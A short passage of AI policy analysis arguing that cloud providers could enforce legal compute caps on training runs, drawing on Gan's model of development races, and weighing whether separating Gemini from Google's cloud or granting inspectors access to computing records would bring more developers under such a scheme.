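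Cloud companies are better suited to enforcing a limit on computing, because they can measure it. In Gan's model, such a limit also slows a race more than requiring a minimum amount of safety work does. A provider could stop a training run when it reached the legal maximum, whatever the developer's rivals were doing. A cap on all AI research, like the one in California's SB 27, would be harder to enforce, because AI agents doing research can look much like AI agents serving customers.

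The scheme would cancel the effect of an additional developer only if the law set the same terms at every cloud company and heavily punished lenient ones. It would also have to cover nearly all the leading developers, since in Gan's model a slowdown by only one of them achieves much less than a slowdown by all. If the terms applied to OpenAI and Anthropic but not to Google, Meta and SpaceX, those three could keep racing on their own chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have a strong case for being released from the limit.

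Separating Gemini from Google's cloud would bring one more leading developer under the scheme, because Gemini's developer would have to rent its chips from a company with no stake in its success. Inspectors could get much of the same information without a breakup if they had the right to read Google's computing records, a right they would need at Meta in any case.
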